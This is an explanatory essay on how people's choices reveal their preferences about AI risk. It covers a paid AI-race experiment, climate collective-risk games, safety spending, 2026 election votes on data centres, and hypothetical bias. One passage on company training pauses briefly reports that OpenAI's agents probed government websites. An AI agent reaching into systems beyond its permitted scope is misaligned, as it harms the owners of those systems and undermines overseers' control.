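Bostrom warns that people's stated preferences may not match their interests. Respondents may disagree about the risk, care about a grandchild or future generations, misjudge what is good for them, or give the answer that sounds most respectable. A pollster could separate some of these reasons by asking people about their health, the risk they expect from AI and whether they expect it to produce treatments in time to help them. If old and sick people expected the risk to be low and the treatments to arrive in time, but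 still wanted a long delay, doubts about AI medicine could not explain their answer, and concern for other people would become a more likely reason.

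## A laboratory race with real payments

Bostrom's calculations give the best launch date for someone who is free to choose it, but a developer that waits may lose to a rival that doesn't. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people in a small version of this race and paid them according to how they did.

### The rules of the race

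The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, and 340 completed the experiment. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The players' average age was 28, half were women and 44% came from South Africa. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on their choices.

Players raced in pairs, each representing a company that wanted "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. A Safe move took a player forward one step, and an Unsafe move one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races should last nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won £2, or each player won £1 if they tied.

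Players also earned a little in every round. If both chose Safe, each earned 2p, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 4p. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 4.8p and the Safe player 1.2p. Choosing Unsafe therefore paid 2.8p more per round, whatever the rival did.

At the end of the race, the winner could suffer a "setback" and lose everything she had earned in it. Her risk was the share of her moves that were Unsafe multiplied by her group's maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who played Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% risk. The loser faced no setback and kept her payments from each round.

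Before each choice, players could see both sides' previous moves, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. They did not know who their rival was or when the race would end.

### What a selfish player should do

Suppose the maximum risk is 60%. In the first round, a woman plays Safe and earns 1.2p, while her rival plays Unsafe and earns 4.8p. He is now half a step ahead. If both play Safe for the next eight rounds, he wins. Only one of his nine moves was Unsafe, so he has a 6.7% risk of a setback and otherwise keeps £2.21. She gets 17p.

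A single Unsafe move can therefore win the race at little risk if the rival doesn't respond. The table shows a player's average earnings when both players make the same choice in every round.

| Choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | £1.18 | £1.18 | £1.18 |
| She is Safe, he is Unsafe | £0.11 | £0.11 | £0.11 |
| She is Unsafe, he is Safe | £2.19 | £0.97 | £0.24 |
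| Both Unsafe | £1.22 | £0.54 | £0.14 |

If these were the only two options, a player who cared only about money should always play Unsafe when the maximum risk is 10%. At 60% and 90%, she should do whatever she expects her rival to do. Both players would earn more if both played Safe, but at 60% she should play Safe only if she is at least 68% confident that he will too. At 90%, she needs only 3% confidence because Unsafe pays so badly.

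Players could also respond to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that open with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. When the maximum risk is 10% or 60%, a player does better to open with Unsafe if other players do. At 90%, the best of the four is to open with Safe and then copy. Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, a player using this strategy ends up half a step behind, so she can neither win nor suffer a setback. In a nine-round race she earns 33p, more than the 14p she would average by playing Unsafe from the start.

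Even at 90%, mutual safety is fragile. A player who knows that her rival copies her could play Safe for four rounds and Unsafe from the fifth. The race might end after just one Unsafe move. She would average about £1.29, compared with £1.18 if she stayed Safe.

### The level of risk made little difference

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, but the results did not support this.

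Participants played Unsafe less often at the two higher risks than at 10%, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049 for each comparison). A figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the averages and test results show less Unsafe play at the higher risks.

Even this small drop may not be due to the risk. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the other two groups behaved, and the three groups played on different dates. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group. When the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, they found no clear difference between the three risk levels.

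People who cared only about money and calculated well should have reacted far more strongly to changes in the risk. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the original researchers' model of how the four strategies spread when players imitate whoever earns most. The model predicts 99% Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. The original researchers could match the real results only by assuming that earnings had a weak influence and that players often switched strategy at random.

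### The rival's last move, and being behind

People did respond to their rivals. The researchers used a regression to estimate how a player's next choice was related to the previous round and the players' positions. The table converts their results into percentages for an invented player who has a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe if the race is level and both players have just played Safe.

| Previous round | One step behind | Level | One step ahead |
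|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 57% | 50% | 43% |
| She was Safe, he was Unsafe | 66% | 65% | 63% |
| She was Unsafe, he was Safe | 41% | 45% | 49% |
| Both Unsafe | 65% | 69% | 73% |

In a level race, a player's chance of playing Unsafe is 50% after both players chose Safe and 69% after both chose Unsafe. Most of the increase is linked to the rival's move, because the chance is already 65% when only the rival chose Unsafe. Pham and colleagues reanalysed the same data and got almost identical results.

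The link with the rival's behaviour was weaker and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057) in the researchers' pre-planned analysis, which accounted for some pairs being more inclined to play Unsafe throughout. Part of the apparent reaction to rivals may therefore come from pairs in which both players favoured Unsafe anyway.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, those who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's opening move (p = 0.113). After choosing Unsafe themselves, players instead chose it more often when they were ahead. Averaged over all situations, being ahead or behind had no clear effect.

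Habit may explain the reversal. Only an Unsafe move can put a player ahead, so people who usually play Unsafe are more likely to be in front. Pham and colleagues found that winners had played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. Researchers could separate the effect of position from that of habit by giving a randomly chosen player a one-step head start.

Pham and colleagues also sorted the players into four rough types. Half tended to open with Unsafe and respond to their rival, and 39% started cautiously. Only 6% mainly tried to catch up.

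### Attitudes to risk

Before the race, each player chose one of six gambles for real money. The safest paid 56p for certain, and the riskiest paid either 4p or £1.40 on the flip of a coin. The researchers expected these choices to predict who would play Unsafe, but the correlation was almost zero (-0.015). In Jason Jones's daily survey, by contrast, people who were more willing to take risks supported AI development more.

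One likely reason is that both options in the game were risky. Someone who always plays Safe can't suffer a setback, but she gets only 11p if her rival always plays Unsafe. A player who dislikes risk could therefore choose Unsafe to avoid losing the prize. A single choice between gambles is also a crude measure of attitude to risk, so the study could have missed a small relationship.

### Would they have taken the risk without a rival?

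Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't measure how much competition increased risk-taking. Measuring that would require a comparison group who played alone with the £2 prize guaranteed.

A lone player who cared only about money would have little reason to play Unsafe. If she earned what a player earns against a Safe rival, she would make £2.18 by always playing Safe. Always playing Unsafe would earn her an average of £2.19 when the maximum risk is 10%, but only £0.97 at 60% and £0.24 at 90%. At the two higher levels, the only financial reason to play Unsafe is that somebody else might win. People chose it more than half of the time, which fits the idea that competition made them take risks. But some might also have chosen it when playing alone, because they misunderstood the risk or found Safe boring.

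Fernández Domingos and Han review other contest experiments that give more direct support. People often take bigger risks when doing so improves their position relative to others, when they are unlikely to win, or when the winner takes most of the reward. These effects vary with the contest's rules and with people's sex, current rank and earlier results.

Mathematical models of AI races suggest that the number of rivals matters too. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. With enough firms, they all race even though each would expect to be worse off if it won. The laboratory race had only two players, so it couldn't test this.

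The experiment also could not test a pause, because players had to move forward in every round and had no way to agree on a slower pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race in which the firm that is behind always races, while the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can support and then stops until safety or its rival catches up.

### A risk that falls on the winner

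A player who chose Unsafe risked only her own money. She could stop her rival from winning the prize, but her setback took nothing from him, and nobody outside the game could lose anything. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about how people value other people's safety. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they studied private risk, whereas many real safety failures would also harm other companies or the public.

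If outsiders' earnings had been at risk, some players might have been more careful, because they would risk their own £2 but not a stranger's. Others might have been less careful, because someone else would lose the money. Researchers could test this by making the setback wipe out a non-player's earnings and comparing the results with the original version.

The stakes were also only £2, and players who lost it gave up nothing they had owned before the experiment, so the percentages are a poor guide to how much danger a real developer would accept.

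Role-playing games have much larger imagined stakes but pay nothing for good decisions. In Intelligence Rising, people play company executives and government leaders during the development of advanced AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the game's developers usually see a race emerge, in which the companies stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally. The players have imaginary populations to protect, but they may also race because they think an executive would.

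### Games in which the whole group can lose

Climate researchers have paid people to play games in which one person's selfishness endangers everyone in the group. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) designed the original in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Each of six players started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, players kept whatever they hadn't paid. If it fell short, they had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing everything they had left, depending on the version. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* later repeated the 90% version.

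If every player paid a fair share of €20, each kept the other €20 for certain. If nobody paid, players would keep an average of €36 at a 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%, so paying was clearly worthwhile for the group only at 90%. Even then, only about half of the groups reached the target, and the others narrowly missed it.

A longer version in Spain used the same 60% and 90% risks as the AI race. In *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas*, six players each received 100 points a day for 28 days and together had to contribute 300 a day, or 50 each, to avert the danger. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, players contributed about 48 points on average when the risk was 60% and 51 when it was 90%, according to *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*. The increase was small, but it took the average past the required 50 points.

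These players responded to the higher risk in the expected direction, while players in the AI race did not. The games differ in more than whether the danger is shared, so this contrast doesn't show that people care more about a shared danger. In the climate games, someone who pays to avert the shared loss also protects herself, and no rival can take a prize from her because she paid. Everyone who could lose money could also help prevent the loss, so the climate games don't include people who bear the risk without having a choice.

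*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups in another collective-risk game were better at avoiding a shared loss when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. Communication helped cooperative players keep paying when the group had fallen short, but it didn't change the behaviour of those who wanted others to pay for them.

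In related climate experiments, fear of a disaster made cooperation almost certain when players knew exactly where the danger began, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't. AI developers who wanted to cooperate would face similar uncertainty, because nobody knows how much safety work would prevent a catastrophe.

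## What people do about AI risk, and why it differs from what they say

Few people outside a laboratory choose between safe and unsafe AI development. Most take part in the AI race only as customers, donors, taxpayers and voters, and they have done little in these roles to slow it. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, about 15% of humanity. In an AP-NORC poll that same month, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

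As with robotaxis, the people who use AI may partly be different from the people who worry about it. OpenAI's users live all over the world, and their number doesn't show how many of them want AI to slow down.

### Money and computing power

Public spending on AI safety looks tiny beside investment in AI. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centres, according to Tom's Hardware. The British government's taskforce on safe AI started in 2023 with £100 million, or about £1.50 per resident. Jones considers spending $300 per American on AI safety easy to justify.

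Executives set the first sum and ministers set the second, so the public chose neither. Donations are voluntary, but a few rich people can dominate the total. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million at the time, according to Politico.

Companies also decide how much computing power to give to safety, but outsiders know little about how much they give. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) assumes for his model that a leading developer uses 50% of its computing power to make AI more capable, 45% to serve customers and 5% for safety research. He also cites one developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers, but that share includes all kinds of research, not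 only safety research.

Promises are hard to interpret too. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligence over the next four years. If its computing power doubled every year, that amount would be only 1.25% of its total four years later. Gan also cites a 2024 proposal by Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use, far more than the 5% in his model.

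The training pauses of 2026 were also company choices. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and the Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites. Anthropic said in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Executives who knew about the incidents made these decisions, perhaps partly to protect their companies from lawsuits or regulation. No customer or voter had to give anything up, so the pauses can't show how much the public would sacrifice for safety.

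### AI in the 2026 elections

The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 gave Americans a more direct way to act. Polls gave different pictures of how much AI mattered to them, depending on the question. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC News poll in which only 3% called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that when voters could rate every issue separately, 44% said AI was very important to their vote. That put AI 11th out of 16 issues, far behind the economy at 84%.

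In early exit polls, a still higher share of voters, 56%, called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote (Bolt, 2026, *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning*). But 90% said the same of corruption, 89% of the cost of living, 74% of the war with Iran and 73% of immigration enforcement. A voter could call all five issues major even if only one decided her vote.

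PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about 4 in 10 voters in an Associated Press survey named the economy as the most important issue, and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. If each voter named one issue, that leaves about 3 in 10 for all other issues, including AI.

Voters acted much more decisively when AI was on the ballot by itself. Reason counted 41 local measures on data centres, most of which proposed a ban, a temporary halt or stricter zoning. Opponents of data centres won 39 of them. Some of the people who voted against data centres probably gave up local tax revenue. In polling earlier in the year, more people expected data centres to be good for local taxes than bad for them, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

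Their main reason was probably not survival. Reason, a libertarian magazine that supports data centres, says voters worried most about electricity prices, and CBS News had found concerns about the environment and local resources. Opinions of AI also mattered somewhat, because voters who thought AI would help society were more open to a nearby data centre than those who thought it would do more harm than good. But a town that bans a data centre does little to slow AI if the company builds it in the next county.

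### Saving for distant generations

Barnett thinks people's behaviour shows that they care only modestly about humanity's long-term survival. He points to research on personal finance and on how heavily people discount the future. He argues that if people cared far more about humanity's future than about themselves, parents would set aside most of their income for their descendants or for humanity as a whole. Instead, most people spend it on themselves and their living children.

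Barnett makes a similar point about climate change. After decades of debate, emissions are still rising because people want cheap fossil fuels. He accepts that most people care somewhat about the future of humanity, but doubts that they care about it more than about whether they will develop Alzheimer's disease or whether their parents will die.

The obvious reply is that one person's savings can't change humanity's chances of survival, and that those chances would hardly have improved even if everyone in past centuries had saved a large part of their income. A woman who leaves $100,000 to descendants she will never meet makes them richer if they exist, but does almost nothing to make their existence more likely.

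People a century from now may not need money saved for them. If incomes grow by 2% a year, they will be about seven times as rich as people today. A woman who loves her great-great-grandchildren could reasonably spend her money now and still want governments to do everything possible to keep them from being killed.

Inferring how people value lives from how they treat money is also risky. In his speech *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), Andrew Leigh notes that economists often discount the future at 3% to 5% a year. At 5%, one life today is worth more than eight billion lives 500 years from now. Leigh thinks most people would reject that conclusion. That presumably includes many who would use a 5% rate to compare investments.

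Given this reply, low saving is only weak evidence that people are indifferent, but the reply doesn't show that they care a great deal. Someone who makes it might expect people to protect humanity in a direct vote on whether to risk extinction for a few more years of life. The closest evidence is the Australian survey, in which half of respondents refused to accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for 20 more years of life and an end to climate change. That split is too even to predict the result of a vote with confidence.

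### Does fear of extinction make people impatient?

People might also save less because they fear extinction. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, examine this possibility with a mathematical model. Each year, a person dies of ordinary causes with probability *m*, and humanity becomes extinct with probability *M*. A selfish person multiplies the value of anything she will enjoy *t* years from now by the chance that she will be alive to enjoy it:

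(1 − m)<sup>t</sup> × (1 − M)<sup>t</sup>

If she has a 1% chance of dying alone within the next year and a 1% chance of dying along with everyone else, she values a pleasure next year at about 98% of the same pleasure today. It makes no difference to her which way she would die.

The difference between ordinary death and extinction matters to someone who cares about her family as much as herself. If births replace deaths, her children can enjoy her savings after she dies, so the risk of ordinary death doesn't make her impatient. Only the risk of extinction does, because extinction would leave nobody to enjoy them. Her multiplier is therefore (1 − M)<sup>t</sup>.

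Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to see extinction as more likely will care less about the future, and so have less reason to invest in preventing extinction. They make one exception, for a measure that people believe will lower the risk.

A higher risk of extinction makes a selfish person more impatient, but it also makes effective safety work more valuable to her. Suppose her yearly risk of ordinary death is 1% and all yearly risks stay constant. If the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1%, she can expect to live about 91 more years, and cutting the extinction risk by a tenth adds 0.8 years. If the extinction risk is 1%, she can expect about 50 more years, and cutting it by a tenth adds 2.6 years, about three times as much. Impatience should therefore outweigh the case for safety work mainly among people who doubt that anything will work.

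The paper predicts a link between fear and impatience but doesn't test it, because it has no data on how people behaved after learning about extinction risk. The effect would also be very hard to detect. In the 2018 survey of Americans, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 1% over 50 years, or about 0.02% a year. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which people discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, though that figure is very uncertain. Even someone who expected a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years would add only about half a percentage point to that rate.

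Fear of extinction is too small to explain why people save so little for distant generations, so economists can't use people's impatience to tell whether they believe the warnings about AI.

### Using today's AI and delaying tomorrow's

One explanation for the gap is that surveys and purchases involve different choices. AP-NORC asked about the pace of AI development in a whole country, while a student deciding whether to use a chatbot for her homework compares the time she saves with the price, which may be zero. She could sincerely want companies to wait five years before releasing anything more powerful and still use the current version every day in the meantime.

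Many people may hold views like hers, since the September CBS News poll found that most Americans wanted to slow AI development but very few wanted to stop it. People with these opinions have no reason to give up the AI they already use.

This explains why so many people use AI better than it explains why so few take other action. People can ask for slower development by donating to a group that campaigns for a pause or voting for a candidate who promises one. Someone who says they want a delay but does neither must have another reason for not acting.

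### A slightly dangerous product

A person may have no selfish reason to pay for safety that everyone shares. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) gives the example of someone who can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human lawyer for $10,000. He believes that AI systems like this one are gradually taking power away from humanity, and he cares about that. But hiring the AI lawyer would add very little to the problem, and he is unwilling to pay thousands of dollars more to avoid such a small harm.

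Private and public choices can differ greatly. In a hypothetical case, a billion people use an AI assistant, and each gains $500 a year from it after paying for it. One year of their combined use raises the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Each customer is responsible for one billionth of that increase, or one in a trillion.

The table shows the choice facing a selfish customer who values her own life at $10 million, the usual value of a statistical life.

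| Her choice | What she gives up | What the extra safety is worth to her |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using the assistant alone | $500 | A thousandth of a cent |
| Ban it for everyone, if her vote decides | $500 | $10,000 |

She should use the assistant and also vote to ban it. An economist who saw only the purchase might conclude that she would accept a 0.1-percentage-point risk of death for $500, even though she would pay up to $10,000 to remove that risk.

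Her purchase is still evidence about how much she cares for strangers. A one-in-a-trillion risk to eight billion people causes 0.008 deaths on average, or one death for every 125 customers. If she knew this and valued a stranger's life at more than $62,500, she should give up the assistant even if nobody else did. The reply that one person can't change humanity's chances therefore works less well for very generous people than for selfish ones.

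Even a very generous customer could keep using the assistant if she thought giving it up would achieve nothing. AI Impacts points out that people have less reason to hold back from using a dangerous system when they expect others to use it enough to destroy humanity anyway.

The same problem can affect people with far more power than a customer. In another of its examples, someone must decide whether to deploy the largest AI model so far or try to call off the project. He thinks there is a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one. He values humanity's future highly, but calling off the project would badly damage his career, so he goes ahead. All the harm from stopping would fall on him, while most of the benefit would go to others.

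Leigh describes governments in similar terms, and adds that many of the people they would protect have not been born and can't vote or pay for their own protection. Companies can sell a more capable AI, but much of the benefit of their safety research goes to rivals and later generations. The logic is strong, but none of these arguments measures how much of the public's inaction on AI comes from leaving others to pay rather than from indifference.

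### Do people exaggerate in surveys?

People may promise more in surveys than they would actually give. Economists call this hypothetical bias, and they measure it by offering the same choice with imaginary money and with real money, either to the same people or to two similar groups. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) combined 28 such studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*. Across 83 comparisons, the median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, though in a few it was far higher.

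At the median, people who say they would pay $135 actually pay $100. If America's 130 million households said they would pay an average of $100 each for AI safety, the total would be $13 billion. Adjusting for that gap would reduce it to $9.6 billion, and even if people exaggerated threefold, $4.3 billion would remain. Bias of this size would make surveys a poor basis for setting a budget, but the adjusted total would still be large.

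The bias could be larger for AI. Murphy and colleagues found weak evidence that people exaggerate more about public goods, and nobody has experience buying protection from an AI catastrophe. Their ratio also applies to amounts of money, not opinions, so it can't be used to correct the 64% who say AI is developing too fast.

A person who tells a pollster that he supports a national tax for AI safety and then refuses to donate does not necessarily show hypothetical bias, because everyone would have to pay the tax, while he would make the donation alone.

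### Little attention or little belief?

People may also mean what they say about AI but rarely think about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI as a smaller problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet in other polls, around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI.

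Internet searches for "AI extinction" also remained extremely rare, even after the 2023 open letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when news outlets reported suicides linked to AI.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* comes from people who want to mobilise the public, and who use these results to argue for campaigning on jobs and children. The results also predate the events of 2026. In Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), a survey of 5,062 American adults from 28 September to 4 October, half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. About as many were very concerned about people being unable to find work (48%), and more were very concerned about the price of petrol and energy (74%).

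Worrying about the economy is different from fearing for one's life. People may also do nothing about AI risk because they pay it little attention or because they don't believe in it. A woman who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing her may do nothing this month because she is preoccupied with paying her rent. Her neighbour may do nothing because he considers the danger imaginary, like the three-quarters of Australians who told Roy Morgan that AI posed no risk of human extinction within two decades. A reminder might be enough to get her to act, but he would first need evidence that the danger is real.

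Disbelief also can't fully explain the gap between what people say and what they do. Someone who thinks extinction is impossible may still want slower development to protect his job, and the data centre votes suggest that people will act on such concerns when they can.

### Nothing to vote for

Many people who want slower AI development may have had no useful way to choose it. In July 2026, 51% of Americans told Pew Research Center that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. Some of them may not have known what the parties proposed, but people who see no acceptable policy on offer can't show by voting that they want one.

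Most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, according to CBS News, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. President Trump has praised data centres, and his voters could not vote against that view without also voting against his party's other policies. The local measures let people vote on data centres alone.

AI may also have mattered less to voters because candidates agreed about it. Democrats who featured data centres prominently in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason magazine suggests that Republicans had turned against data centres too, so the issue didn't help voters choose between candidates. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more likely to try the message. Either way, a candidate's poor result doesn't show that voters rejected it.

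Politicians have little reason to offer a policy if they think voters won't notice it. In an April 2026 survey, only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI and data centres to be among voters' top three issues, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living (Punchbowl News, *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026). If staff advise candidates to ignore AI for this reason, voters who do care about it can't show that by how they vote.

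Customers have even less choice. In one scenario in Gan's model, a developer moves computing power from customers to safety research during the 18 months in which AI becomes more capable than the best human experts. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 25% to 14%. These numbers depend on his assumptions about the danger, but anyone who accepts them and wants to stay alive should gladly make that trade. No customer can make it alone, because cancelling her subscription for two months would not move the developer's computing power to safety research.

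A lack of options doesn't fully explain why people don't act. They can donate to campaigns, write to politicians and join protests, and most of those who say AI is moving too fast probably do none of these things. But each of these actions depends on many other people joining in, so the lack of options is hard to separate from the public-good problem.

### Telling the explanations apart

A state government could distinguish between most of these explanations by holding a binding vote on a tax of $50 per household for AI safety research. Before the vote, pollsters would ask a random sample of voters how they planned to vote, and invite another random sample to donate $50 to the same research. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it accounts for most of the gap between what people say and what they do.

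| Explanation | What researchers should observe |
|---|---|
| Surveys and purchases are different choices | People who call AI development too fast keep using today's AI but vote to delay the next generation |
| Safety is a public good | Many people vote for the tax, but few donate the same amount |
| Hypothetical bias | Far more people say they will vote for the tax than do |
| Low attention | A reminder of the danger makes people more likely to donate, without changing how large they think it is |
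| Disbelief | A reminder has no effect, but evidence that raises people's estimate of the danger does |
| No way to act | People who did nothing before support a credible policy, or pay more for a product from a safer developer, once they can |

A high vote for the tax would fit both the public-good explanation and the lack of a way to act. The donations would help to distinguish them, because many people should donate when invited if they had only lacked somewhere useful to send their money, but most should still refuse if they had been leaving others to pay.

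The researchers would have to make sure people believed the tax money would reduce the risk from AI. Otherwise, a voter who was terrified of AI might reject the tax because she expected the state to waste the money, and the researchers couldn't distinguish her from a voter who didn't care.

Researchers could run a cheaper test by comparing the results of the 41 local measures of 2026 with pre-election polls of residents, where such polls exist. Residents would face the same choice in the poll and the election, so most of any difference would come from hypothetical bias, late changes of mind or turnout. If the results closely matched the polls, exaggeration would be a less likely explanation for the public's inaction on AI, at least when people can vote directly on a local issue.
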